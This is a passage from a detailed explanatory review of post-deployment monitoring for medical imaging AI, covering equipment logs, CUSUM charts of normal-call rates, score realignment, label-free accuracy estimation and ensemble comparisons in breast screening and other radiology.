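The main objection to this kind of monitoring is that a change in the images need not affect accuracy. Badea and colleagues tested this by altering the internal features of two public chest X-ray classifiers in ways that did not affect the final layer's outputs, which all stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. A monitor that tracked the features raised an alarm in all six trials, and one that tracked the outputs raised none.

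They also applied 30 visible alterations, such as blur, noise and changes in brightness. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. They measured harm mainly with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the true answer. The size of the change in features predicted this harm no better than assuming the average loss every time, whereas the average change in the predicted probabilities cut the prediction error by about half. But a feature measure best predicted losses in AUC, so a hospital cannot rely on the outputs alone.

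The opposite failure, in which the monitor misses a real decline, is worse for autonomous reporting. Badea and colleagues added a constant to every score from two further classifiers. The larger constants worsened the Brier score, but the feature monitor raised no alarm in any of the six trials. Adding a constant preserves the ranking of the images but shifts their scores relative to the threshold, which is roughly how version 7 of CAD4TB came to miss more cases. The trials were artificial and used archived images, and a real change of scanner would usually alter the features as well.

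Image monitoring has trouble detecting a change that affects only the cancers, because visible cancers make up just 0.7% of the mammograms in the example programme. If every one of them began to look different while the healthy breasts stayed the same, the gap in any single feature could be at most 0.7 percentage points, and a gap must reach 1.7 points to stand out in a month. Image monitoring therefore depends on the healthy images changing too. A new machine would normally change both, but a shift towards smaller or fainter tumours would not.

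### What happens after an alarm

Supporters reply that an alarm only starts an investigation. Kore and colleagues suggest using alarms to decide when to pay for expert labels, and Soin and colleagues would ideally pause the algorithm while someone checks it. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes an example from outside imaging. In mid-2023, a monitor at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, detected a shift in the values of one blood test used by a model of hospitalisation risk. The team reran the model with and without corrected values and concluded that the same shift in a more important input could have affected the predictions, which implies that this one had little effect.

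Clalit could answer the question because it had a corrected value to put back, but a mammogram from a new machine has no corrected version. A software upgrade is easier to investigate if the hospital keeps the raw data and can process it with both the old and new software. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (Soliman, 2026) did this with CT scans, comparing a soft and a sharp version of each. The nodule detector was equally confident on both, but its measurements differed enough to move eight of 155 nodules into another size category, which can change the recommended follow-up.

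Where no such comparison is possible, pausing protects patients but does little to show whether the algorithm's performance has dropped. Suppose the example programme tests each of its ten machines weekly at the usual 5% significance level. Chance alone would produce about 26 alarms a year. If every alarm sent that machine's mammograms back to radiologists for two weeks, they would read about 6,000 mammograms that the algorithm would otherwise have cleared, a tenth of the reading the algorithm saves.

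That may be acceptable, but two weeks on one machine would yield fewer than three visible cancers. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes at least 150, which that machine would need more than two years to collect. So the hospital would have to either restart the algorithm without knowing whether it had got worse or find the cancers elsewhere, as the Scottish team did.

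### Logging equipment changes

A much simpler way to monitor is to keep a dated list of every machine, its software version, the algorithm's version and the threshold in use, and to recheck the algorithm after any new entry. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system that records the inputs, outputs, time and algorithm version for every run. According to Soliman, a practice parameter that the American College of Radiology approved in May 2026 recommends that departments keep an inventory of tools and versions, test algorithms locally before use, and define in advance when to stop.

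The log has a large advantage over statistics because it needs only one image. The first mammogram with an unfamiliar software version in its header can stop autonomous reporting on that machine, with no need to wait for 4,000 more. The Scottish upgrade, the replacement machine in St. Gallen and the new versions of CAD4TB would all have triggered a recheck on the first day.

A log cannot show whether a change matters, and it misses changes that nobody records. Soliman found that CT images processed by two different methods carried the same label, "STANDARD", in the header field for the processing filter. Four simple measurements of noise and sharpness, taken from the pixels, distinguished such images almost perfectly on a test object (AUC 0.995). In simulations, extra noise also lowered the confidence of the one detector tested, mostly for nodules under 6 mm, though it rarely caused an outright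 miss. A log would also show nothing if younger women started coming for screening, or if radiographers gradually changed how they position breasts.

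## The case for automatic monitoring: normal-call rates and score distributions

Changes that don't appear in an equipment log can still alter the algorithm's scores. A hospital can track those scores simply, by calculating the normal-call rate each week or by comparing a histogram of all the scores with an earlier one.

Normal-call rates and score distributions are the easiest signals to collect because the algorithm already produces them. The hospital does not have to store images, run a second neural network or wait for diagnoses, and a spreadsheet is enough to track the normal-call rate. The rate is also easy to interpret. If it rises from 60% to 62% in the example programme, 2,000 more women a year receive a normal report that no radiologist has checked.

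A weekly count of normal calls would have revealed both of the recorded faults in which an algorithm flagged too little. If a site in St. Gallen had replaced a Siemens machine with a Philips one and kept the shared threshold, its normal-call rate would have risen from 76.5% to 95.0%. On a machine that takes about 190 mammograms a week, chance typically moves the rate by only three percentage points. In South Africa, the update to version 7 of CAD4TB cut the share of people sent for testing by more than three-quarters.

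The histogram can show changes that the normal-call rate misses, because the rate measures only the share of scores below the threshold. If a new machine spreads the scores out, some healthy mammograms move above the threshold and others move below it, so the rate can stay at 60% while the histogram widens. Comparing whole histograms also shows scores drifting towards the threshold before many have crossed it.

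Onieva, Louis and colleagues (2022), in *Model Drift Analysis in Real-World Use of an AI Breast Cancer Screening*, tracked such a rate for a year in their commercial software, which sorts mammograms into suspicious and not suspicious. The software processed 303,222 examinations in 66 clinical settings in the United States. At each of its three operating points, the share marked suspicious never differed by more than 1.5 percentage points between any two months. The researchers concluded that the software had not drifted significantly.

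That conclusion is too broad for the data. The abstract, from the vendor DeepHealth, pools all 66 settings. If the settings were equal in size, a ten-point change at one of them would have moved the pooled share of suspicious results by 0.15 points. A steady share is also weak evidence of how many cancers were among the results not marked suspicious.

### The cumulative sum chart

The example programme screens about 1,923 women a week. Its weekly normal-call rate varies by chance alone, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,923), or about 1.1 percentage points. Suppose a fault, Fault A, raises the rate from 60% to 62%. The rise is less than two standard errors, so one week at 62% is weak evidence of a fault, but a month of such weeks would be unlikely to occur by chance.

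The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page developed for factories, adds up these small deviations. It keeps two running totals, one for rises and one for falls:

S_hi(i) = max(0, S_hi(i−1) + x_i − μ₀ − K)

S_lo(i) = max(0, S_lo(i−1) + μ₀ − K − x_i)

Here x_i is the rate in week i and μ₀ is the average rate during a stable reference period. K is the allowance, the size of deviation that the chart ignores each week so that harmless fluctuations don't build up. The chart raises an alarm when either total passes the decision limit, H. Users normally set both K and H in units of σ, the usual week-to-week standard deviation, so that K = kσ and H = hσ. They often set k to half the change they want to detect, measured in σ, and h to 4 or 5.

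With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the example programme has an allowance of 0.56 points and a decision limit of 5.6. Four invented weeks after Fault A might look like this:

| Week | Normal-call rate | Change in S_hi | S_hi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% | +0.94 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 62.4% | +1.84 | 2.78 |
| 3 | 61.2% | +0.64 | 3.42 |
| 4 | 63.0% | +2.44 | 5.86 |

The alarm comes in week 4, although no single week is three standard errors above normal. Fault A takes between four and five weeks to detect on average, according to a standard approximation. By then, the algorithm has cleared about 170 mammograms that it would previously have passed to a radiologist. With the same settings, a false alarm occurs about once in nine years.

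A higher limit or a larger allowance makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. The number of examinations matters as much as these settings. If Fault A affects only one of the programme's ten machines, the overall rate rises by just 0.2 points. A separate chart for that machine has a standard error of 3.5 points a week and, at the same settings, takes about seven months to raise the alarm. Ten such charts would also produce about one false alarm a year in total.

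### The test on Emory mammograms

In *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues from the US Food and Drug Administration and several universities tested the chart on mammograms from Emory University. They used 12,800 examinations that radiologists had read as normal or benign. Each simulated day, they ran 100 of these through an algorithm that had won an international competition. After 60 days, they began passing the images through a noise-removing filter first, as a clinic might do without telling the algorithm's maker. The algorithm's specificity rose from 83.7% to 87.6%. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times with different random draws.

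| Decision limit (h) | Allowance (k) | Average detection delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.1 days | 285 days |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4.1 days | 990 days |
| 4 | 1 | 7.1 days | 14,979 days |
| 5 | 1 | 8.9 days | none occurred |

In the 2026 journal article *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis Using CUSUM*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues charted the test negativity rate, or normal-call rate, which can be measured without diagnoses. The chart detected a change of 1.5 standard deviations after an average of five days, with about 293 days between false alarms.

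Specificity and the normal-call rate stay almost identical in screening because nearly every woman is healthy. In the example programme they are 60.4% and 60.0%. The chart therefore works without diagnoses but mostly measures what happens to healthy women.

Each of the five days is one data point, and the standard deviation depends on how many examinations go into each. Prathapan and colleagues suggest that an average of 40 examinations a day is enough for a reasonably steady figure. If a service with the example programme's 60% rate examined 40 women a day, 1.5 standard deviations would be nearly 12 percentage points. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. In a separate simulation with artificial data, a fall of 0.6 standard deviations took 27 to 424 days to detect, depending on the settings.

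The delays in the table may also be too short. The conference paper gives a standard deviation of 2.5 points for daily specificity, but the usual formula for 100 independent examinations gives 3.7. Scoring several images per examination might explain the smaller figure. With a standard deviation of 3.7 points, the delay for the most sensitive chart would be nearly eight days.

The simulations also assume a sudden change, a stable starting period and days drawn at random from the same pool. Real services have busy weeks, mobile units that visit different towns, and women attending for the first time. German radiologists recall about 95 in every 1,000 first-time attenders and 26 in every 1,000 others, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). If an algorithm also scores first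 mammograms as more suspicious, its normal-call rate will drop when a programme starts inviting women in their forties, even if nothing is wrong with the algorithm. Separate charts for different groups of women would help. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (Kundu, Doo and colleagues, 2025) applies CUSUM to patient subgroups in this way, but to measures such as sensitivity, which require diagnoses.

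The noise filter also made the algorithm call more healthy mammograms normal, which on its own would be an improvement. In the conference paper, Prathapan and colleagues did not measure how the filter affected calls on mammograms with cancer, because the collection contained too few. If the filter had also blurred small tumours, the chart would have looked almost the same.

### A fault confined to the cancers

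Fault B, the fault in the example programme's original table, adds 42 visible cancers a year to the cleared examinations, which is less than one a week among about 1,150 cleared. The programme would need about 5.4 million examinations, or 54 years of screening, before the change in the normal-call rate reached two standard errors. A histogram of the scores would be no better, since only 42 of 100,000 have moved.

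Fault B is plausible. An update might make an algorithm worse at recognising one type of tumour without changing its scores for healthy breasts. In the Norwegian comparison of Transpara versions, 11 cancers no longer received the top score after an update that improved the product overall.

The cancer detection rate, the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened, is more informative here. Radiologists in the example programme can find at most 679 visible cancers a year before Fault B and at most 637 after it, a fall from 6.8 to 6.4 per 1,000. The yearly number of cancers varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √679, or 26. A fall of 42 is therefore only 1.6 standard deviations, even if the programme knows its normal detection rate exactly. If it can compare only with the previous year, which also varies by chance, the fall is about 1.2 standard deviations.

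A CUSUM chart of the monthly number of cancers would do somewhat better. If it were set to signal only falls, with a false alarm about once a decade, it would detect Fault B after about a year and a half on average. By then, more than 60 additional women with a visible cancer would have received a normal report.

*Prospective post-marketing surveillance of AI for breast cancer screening in clinical practice* (Byng, Bunk and colleagues, 2022) reports nine months of data from six German screening units, covering 60,472 examinations, some read with the help of Vara's algorithm and some without. The odds of finding a cancer were 11% higher with the algorithm, but the confidence interval was wide, running from 6% lower to 31% higher. Fault B lowers detection by 6%, which matches the lower end of that interval.

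### Choosing what to compare with

Every chart needs a reference, and a company that serves many hospitals has several to choose from. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues, 2025) compared five arrangements in a simulation. The algorithm used MRI scans to predict whether chemotherapy before surgery would eliminate a breast cancer. The researchers treated four sources of data as four hospitals, added artificial drift to the algorithm's outputs, and used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to look for it.

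One arrangement pooled the outputs of all four hospitals into a single monitor. The other four arrangements gave each hospital its own monitor, and each used a different reference: the hospital's own validation cases, the validation cases of all hospitals together, the hospital's first batch of live results, or an adaptive mixture. The adaptive mixture starts with the validation cases of all hospitals and gives more weight to the hospital's own results as they arrive, as long as the monitor has not detected drift.

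| Arrangement | Drifting batches detected | Stable batches left alone | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor for all hospitals | 55% | 93% | 0.671 |
| Hospital's first live batch | 66% | 80% | 0.685 |
| Shared reference | 90% | 65% | 0.723 |
| Adaptive reference | 82% | 79% | 0.743 |
| Hospital's own reference | 86% | 86% | 0.774 |

The F1 score combines the share of drift detected with the share of alarms that were correct, and 1 is perfect. The pooled monitor missed nearly half the drift because a change at one hospital was masked by results from the others. The shared reference caught more but raised many false alarms, as one would expect if hospitals differ even when nothing has changed.

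The ranking is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The test set contained 300 cases, one hospital had only 11 reference cases, and the scores varied so much between runs that the differences between arrangements ranked next to each other mean little. The simulated drift consisted of random values, so the results do not show how each arrangement would perform with a new scanner.

The references also miss different problems. If a hospital uses its first live batch as the reference, it treats the algorithm's initial output as normal, so a Philips machine with low scores from the start would never trigger an alarm. An adaptive reference can come to treat a change as normal if the change is slow enough to pass every test. A hospital's own validation cases avoid both problems, but someone has to collect them before the algorithm goes live.

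### Realigning the scores

If a new machine shifts the scores but the algorithm still ranks mammograms as well as before, a hospital can repair the fault without any diagnoses. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* describes a method that converts new scores to the old scale. The team, which included researchers from Mia's maker Kheiron, called it unsupervised prediction alignment. It has three steps:

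1. Collect the scores of recent examinations from the changed machine and those of a reference set. For each score s, work out the share of recent scores at or below it, F_new(s), and do the same for the reference set, F_ref(s).
2. Match each new score to the reference score that has the same share below it, s′ = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(s)), with straight lines to fill the gaps between data points.
3. Convert every later score from that machine in the same way and leave the threshold alone.

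With the Siemens scores from St. Gallen as the reference, the median Philips score of 3 would become 10.

The team trained a model and set its threshold on Hologic mammograms, then tested it on mammograms from three other makers' machines. They measured performance with Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. On IMS Giotto machines in Hungary, alignment raised the index from 0.30 to 0.65. On Siemens and GE machines, the index stayed at roughly 0.6, but alignment largely restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity.

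As few as 250 examinations from the new machine were enough, and one machine in the example programme would collect that many in about nine days. In Scotland, by contrast, Kheiron had to wait for extra confirmed cancers before it could set new thresholds for Mia.

The method assumes that disease is as common as before. Alignment forces the new scores into the old distribution, so the algorithm clears the same share of examinations as it used to, whatever caused the change. This is harmful if the scores rose because more patients are ill.

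At a hospital where 20% of chest X-rays show disease, an algorithm that clears 5% of the diseased X-rays and 70% of the healthy ones has a normal-call rate of 57%. If an epidemic doubles the share of diseased X-rays to 40%, the rate should fall to 44%, and the algorithm would miss 20 diseased patients in every 1,000 X-rays. Alignment would bring the rate back up to 57%. If the scores of healthy and diseased patients follow bell curves of equal width, the algorithm would then miss about 55 diseased patients in every 1,000 X-rays.

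In breast screening, the same mistake does much less harm because cancers make up so little of the score distribution. If visible cancers in the example programme doubled to 1,400 a year, the algorithm would miss 42 at its usual sensitivity, and the same calculation suggests that alignment would make it miss about one more. A shift towards women with denser breasts could do more harm, because it changes the scores of many healthy women, and alignment would correct for those changes as if they came from a fault in the machine.

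The team recommends against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unknown. They suggest waiting a few days after detecting a shift before correcting it, so that someone can check whether the patient population has changed. If the new prevalence is known, the hospital can resample the reference set to match it.

Alignment also cannot restore an algorithm's ability to distinguish cancers from healthy breasts. It keeps the examinations in the same order, so it can work no better than a new threshold for deciding which ones to clear. On the Philips machine in St. Gallen, the best new threshold recovered only four of the 12 missed cancers.

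When a hospital aligns scores continuously, the correction keeps returning the normal-call rate to its old value. In the team's simulations, the method corrected each new week using the previous two weeks of examinations. A CUSUM chart of the corrected rate would show almost no change, so the chart has to use the uncorrected scores.

### Vara's monitoring system

Vara's certificate for clearing screening mammograms, announced on 2 September 2026, depends on a monitoring system called ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring). ATMON is the most complete use of these signals on the market for breast screening. According to Vara (2026), it sets and monitors the operating point at each site and tracks mammography hardware changes, system health and daily performance signals. Vara writes in a longer post that ATMON also tracks the cancer detection and recall rates. When the signals move outside defined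 limits, radiologists at the site go back to reading every study.

ATMON therefore combines an equipment log, output monitoring and some outcome data. Vara operates it, tunes the thresholds, and presents findings and decisions to customers in review sessions, according to its *Autonomous AI for European Breast Screening*. The product is available to programmes across Europe, subject to national guidelines, though Vara wrote in September that it did not expect them to adopt it immediately.

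Neither of Vara's announcements gives the limits, the number of examinations behind each signal, the false-alarm rate, or a test of how quickly ATMON detects a known fault. The Next Web also points out that Vara has not named the body that assessed the product. Without these details, outsiders can only estimate what such a system could achieve.

The typical German screening site that used Vara's algorithm in the PRAIM study screened about 40,000 women in 20 months, or some 470 a week. At that volume, a CUSUM chart with the settings used above would take about three months to detect Fault A. If the example programme's figures applied, Fault B would reduce the cancers that a site finds in a year from about 165 to 155, a drop of less than one standard deviation. Tighter limits would detect faults sooner but send more sites back to full reading by mistake. If each of the 12 PRAIM sites had a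 single chart with a false alarm every 293 days, one of them would return to full reading by mistake about every 24 days.

Vara bases its confidence in ATMON on seven years of monitoring and 7.2 million reads. Radiologists were still reading the screening mammograms during those years, because Vara had no certificate for clearing them without a radiologist until September 2026. Its previous certificate, from October 2025, allowed the algorithm to serve as an independent second reader, and Vara (2025) described the monitoring behind it as connected to clinical outcomes. When a radiologist also reads the mammograms, those outcomes include some cancers that the algorithm missed. Once the algorithm clears examinations alone, any cancers among them are missing from the detection rate until a woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening.

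The same difficulty affects PRAIM, which Vara cites as evidence and, as MedTech Dive notes, also funded. The algorithm tagged some examinations as normal, and its "safety net" prompted radiologists to look again when they had called a highly suspicious mammogram normal. At least two radiologists still read every examination, whereas the new certificate lets the algorithm report normal examinations without a radiologist and requires only one for the rest.

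Eisemann and colleagues estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Radiologists using the algorithm had found 17.6% more cancers than those without it. When the team removed every cancer found among the tagged examinations, the advantage was still 16.7%, and the recall rate was 15% lower than without the algorithm. This is encouraging, but the team made the calculation after the fact, and it assumes that all the other examinations still have a second reader and the safety net.

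PRAIM also shows that a normal-call rate can be hard to interpret. Vara had set the threshold to tag an average of 60% of examinations as normal, but the algorithm tagged 56.7%. A chart with 60% as its reference would have raised an alarm, while one based on the first live weeks might not have. The rate was 59.4% among examinations read with the algorithm's support and 53.3% among the others. The same algorithm processed both groups, but some radiologists saw the tag in their worklist and read the examinations marked normal in Vara's software and the rest in their usual software. A monitor that counted only the examinations opened in Vara's software would have recorded a misleading rate.

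Radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations tagged as normal, about one in 5,800. They found 2.3 per 10,000 when reading without the algorithm's support and 1.3 per 10,000 when at least one of them was using it. Chance or a difference between the two groups of women could explain this, but so could radiologists trusting the tag, looking less carefully and missing some cancers. Eisemann and colleagues expected to need two to three years of follow-up to learn how many cancers appeared between screening rounds.

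## The case for automatic monitoring: estimating accuracy without diagnoses

Normal-call rates and score histograms can show that an algorithm's output has changed, but not how many cancers it now misses. Some researchers argue that software can estimate that number within days, either from the scores alone or by comparing the algorithm with others. If they are right, a hospital would not have to wait years for follow-up.

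### Adding up the scores

Confidence-based estimation treats each score as a probability of disease. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that P(disease | score = s) = s for every score s. For example, two in every thousand examinations with a score of 0.002 would show disease.

A cleared examination with a score of 0.002 then adds 0.002 to the expected number of misses. The totals follow by addition:

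- estimated misses = sum of the scores of all cleared examinations
- estimated cancers passed on = sum of the scores of all other examinations
- estimated sensitivity = cancers passed on / (cancers passed on + misses)

Suppose the operating point is 0.003 and seven women have scores of 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0007, 0.002, 0.004, 0.02 and 0.6. The algorithm clears the first four, whose scores add up to 0.003, and sends the other three on, whose scores add up to 0.624. The estimated sensitivity is 0.624 / 0.627, or 99.5%. Seven women are far too few for a useful estimate, but the same calculation works for a whole programme. If the 60,000 cleared examinations in the example programme had an average score of 0.00035, the estimate would be 21 missed cancers, the true number before the fault.

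Neural networks rarely produce calibrated scores by themselves. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a network whose scores for images of vehicles were too close to 0 and 1. Some mammography products, such as Transpara, do not report probabilities at all. The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Engineers choose the constant so that the average confidence matches the accuracy on labelled images.

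A single calibration constant for all images is poorly suited to screening. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) explain that networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one. In screening, where disease is the rare class, that would make the expected number of misses too low. Their tool, MOVAL, calibrates each class separately and combines several measures of confidence. They report that it cut the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks, mainly under acquisition shifts.

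Calibration also requires confirmed cancers with low scores, which are scarce. A labelled set as large as a full year of cleared examinations in the example programme would contain only 21. The standard deviation of that count from chance alone is about 4.6, so the estimate could easily be a fifth too high or too low even without drift.

### When drift breaks the calibration

Suppose a new mammography machine cuts every score to a tenth of its old value, while the seven women and their true risks stay the same.

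| Woman | Score, old machine | Decision | Score, new machine | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | cleared | 0.00001 | cleared |
| 2 | 0.0002 | cleared | 0.00002 | cleared |
| 3 | 0.0007 | cleared | 0.00007 | cleared |
| 4 | 0.002 | cleared | 0.0002 | cleared |
| 5 | 0.004 | passed on | 0.0004 | cleared |
| 6 | 0.02 | passed on | 0.002 | cleared |
| 7 | 0.6 | passed on | 0.06 | passed on |
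| Estimated misses | 0.003 | | 0.0027 | |
| True expected misses | 0.003 | | 0.027 | |

The true number of expected misses rises ninefold, while the estimate falls slightly. But the estimated sensitivity correctly drops to 95.7%, because the same error affects the numerator and denominator and cancels out. The sum of all the scores drops to a tenth of its earlier value, which should alert staff unless they mistake it for a fall in the cancer rate.

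Fault B, which affects only the cancers, does more damage to the method. It moves 42 cancers from above the operating point to below it, where each adds less than 0.003 to the estimated number of misses. That estimate rises from 21 to at most 21.1, while the true number is 63. The estimated sensitivity stays above 96.7%, whatever those 42 cancers scored before, while the true figure is 91%.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which covers risk-scoring systems generally, describes the same weakness. When the relation between the input and the true answer changes, a model can still assign high confidence to predictions that have become wrong. The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) proposes a better estimator for radar, but reports that it may miss errors that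 leave the overall class proportions unchanged.

### The chest X-ray benchmark

The most direct test on medical images comes from Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*. They compared three estimators:

- Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) is the sum of scores described above.
- Difference of confidences (DoC) starts with the accuracy measured on labelled images and subtracts any later fall in average confidence.
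- Average threshold confidence (ATC) finds the confidence level that the right share of labelled images exceeds. If accuracy was 90%, it picks the level that 90% of them exceed. The share of new images above that level is the new estimate.

DoC and ATC originally estimated only overall accuracy. That is nearly useless in screening, because an algorithm that cleared everyone in the example programme would be 99.3% accurate. Flühmann and colleagues therefore applied each method separately to the positive and negative predictions to estimate misses and false alarms.

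In the example programme, this version of ATC would set a second threshold just below the operating point, so that 21 cleared examinations score between the two. The next year, it would estimate misses by counting the examinations that score in that band. Nearly all of them would belong to healthy women. A cancer that scored well below the band would not be counted.

The team used three public collections of chest X-rays from different hospitals, with between 112,120 and 223,228 images each. They trained classifiers on each collection to recognise fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung, then estimated each classifier's accuracy on new images from the same collection and on the other two. The estimates were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points within the same collection and about five points on the other collections.

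CBPE was much worse at estimating sensitivity than accuracy, and it failed badly on positive predictive value, probably because the classifiers' scores were poorly calibrated. The extended version of ATC did best overall. Temperature scaling did not conclusively improve the estimates in the team's preliminary tests, so the gains that Li and colleagues report may not carry over to every classifier.

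The five-point error is a serious limitation for the example programme, since Fault B lowers sensitivity by six points. The error comes from moving a classifier to another hospital, which is probably a larger change than most software upgrades.

Flühmann and colleagues then created two shifts of their own. In the first, they added white bars to the images and trained a classifier on a set in which the bars usually accompanied disease. They tested it on sets in which that link weakened and finally reversed. The estimates followed the decline in performance but remained too optimistic.

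In the second, they varied the share of patients with fluid around the lungs, originally 38%, from 5% to 95%. Every method gave some poor estimates. The sensitivity estimates from CBPE and the extended methods changed with prevalence, although true sensitivity stayed the same. The simpler versions of ATC and DoC estimated sensitivity well but positive predictive value poorly. A hospital would have to know which kind of shift had occurred before it could choose an estimator, so the team recommends running these methods alongside software that detects and identifies shifts. The lowest prevalence they tested, 5%, was still seven times that of the example programme.

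Label-free methods look stronger on the easier task of ranking models. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models by how well they would work at a new hospital, and the rank correlation with their true performance reached 0.943. Such a ranking could help a hospital choose a product, but even a perfect one would not show how many patients the best model misses.

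### Comparing the algorithm with others

A hospital can also run a second or third algorithm on the same examinations and look for disagreement. Venugopal, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *New Epochs in AI Supervision*, all from the company CARPL.ai, call this predictive divergence. They measure it with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions have the same distribution and grows as the distributions separate. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average:

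JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/M(x))

Their second measure, temporal stability, applies the same formula to one algorithm's predictions in successive months. They tested both measures on 3,993 chest X-rays from one clinic, using three commercial algorithms that look for consolidation, a filling of the lung's air spaces that pneumonia can cause. They treated AI1 as the algorithm in clinical use and set a tolerance of 20%, or 0.2.

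| Period | AI1 and AI2 | AI1 and AI3 | AI2 and AI3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2019 | 0.116 | 0.547 | 0.590 |
| February to May 2020, by month | 0.094–0.143 | 0.514–0.538 | 0.568–0.609 |
| June 2020, first wave of COVID-19 | 0.272 | 0.173 | 0.228 |

In June, AI1 agreed less with AI2 and much more with AI3, so it appeared to have got worse when compared with AI2 and better when compared with AI3. Venugopal and colleagues suspect that AI3 had always reported too much consolidation and came to agree with the others once more patients actually had it. Without diagnoses, the study could not establish whether AI1 had become less accurate.

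The temporal measure was clearer. All three algorithms changed sharply between May and June, with divergences of 0.435, 0.505 and 0.465. No earlier value had exceeded 0.183. This is good evidence of a change in the patients, but it does not show whether any of the algorithms had begun to miss disease.

Comparing whole distributions also hides disagreements about individual patients. Two algorithms that each flag 100 patients in 1,000 can have a divergence of zero even if they flag entirely different people.

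### Stanford's ensemble monitor

Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, avoided this problem by comparing algorithms on each scan. They trained five neural networks to find bleeding on head CTs, using up to 18,370 scans from a public competition, and counted how many of the five agreed with a commercial detector that the US regulator had cleared. The method needs only the detector's final answer, so a hospital can use it without knowing how the detector works.

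They tested it on 2,919 scans from Stanford, of which 1,315 showed a bleed. The paper sorts its results by "positive" and "negative" cases, and the counts add up to 1,315 bleeds only if those words refer to the detector's call. Read that way, the results are:

| Detector's result | All five networks agreed | At least one disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged a bleed, correctly | 632 | 151 |
| Flagged a bleed, wrongly | 21 | 39 |
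| Called normal, correctly | 847 | 697 |
| Called normal, missed a bleed | 117 | 415 |

The detector missed 532 bleeds, and at least one network disagreed with it on 415 of them (78%). Of the scans that all five networks agreed were normal, 12% contained a bleed, compared with 37% when at least one disagreed. Both rates are far higher than in routine practice, because the team had assembled a set in which 45% of patients had bleeds.

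Reviewing every disagreement would take too long, so for normal calls the team considered having a radiologist take a closer look only if all five networks disagree with the detector. When 5% of patients have a bleed, this rule produced false alarms on 1.4% of normal calls and raised accuracy by 0.41%. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) conclude in their policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, that at low prevalence the false alarms often outweigh the gains.

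That conclusion makes sense when radiologists read every scan anyway, but the same figures look better under autonomous reporting. They imply that for every 1,000 scans called normal, a radiologist would reread about 18 and find about four bleeds, whereas rereading at random would find about one bleed per 46 scans reread. But the rule would still fail to catch about four in five of the missed bleeds.

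Fang, Johnston and colleagues suggest that hospitals could also track agreement over time to detect drift, but they did not test this.

### Whether the algorithms fail together

A second algorithm is most useful if it fails on different patients from the first. In the example programme, if it misses 3% of visible cancers, independently of the first, it would flag about 20 of the 21 cancers that the first algorithm clears.

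In the Stanford study, errors overlapped much more than they would have if the networks and the detector erred independently. Of the 532 bleeds the detector missed, all five networks also missed 117, or 22%. Even if each network missed half of all bleeds, five independent networks would all miss a given bleed only 3% of the time. The shared errors mostly involved very faint bleeds, or other features that looked like bleeding. The detector's maker has not disclosed its training data, so the team could not tell whether the detector was trained on the same competition scans.

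Commercial products also tend to miss similar cases. *Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions* (2026) tested four haemorrhage detectors on 436 emergency CTs from a hospital in Seoul, 52 of which showed a bleed. Each detector missed between four and eight of the 52, and every missed bleed was below the study's size cut-off. The study does not report how often the detectors missed bleeds in the same patients, which a hospital would need to know before using one detector to check another.

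Monitoring is in greater danger when both algorithms react to equipment in the same way. Suppose a second algorithm flags 17 of the 21 cancers that the first one clears each year. If both algorithms miss another 42 cancers on a new machine, the second still flags 17, but 46 cancers now go unnoticed instead of four. Kheiron's Mia and Google's algorithm both recalled too many women on the Selenia Dimensions, so two products from different companies can err in the same direction on the same machine.

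Comparing products works best when only one has a fault. A clinic running both CAD4TB and qXR could have seen the shares of people they flagged diverge within days of CAD4TB's update to version 7. But it would have had to pay for both, and Venugopal, Gupta and colleagues note that vendors often charge per image.

### The 2026 RSNA review

*Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) combines these signals into a complete monitoring scheme. The review appeared in *RadioGraphics*, a journal of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), and Gerald Lip, the radiologist from the Scottish study of Mia, is a co-author. The scheme tracks how stable the algorithm's inputs and outputs are over time and how far its predictions diverge from a baseline set when it went live. It also uses the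 uncertainty of individual predictions to help staff decide which examinations to review first when diagnoses are late or unavailable.

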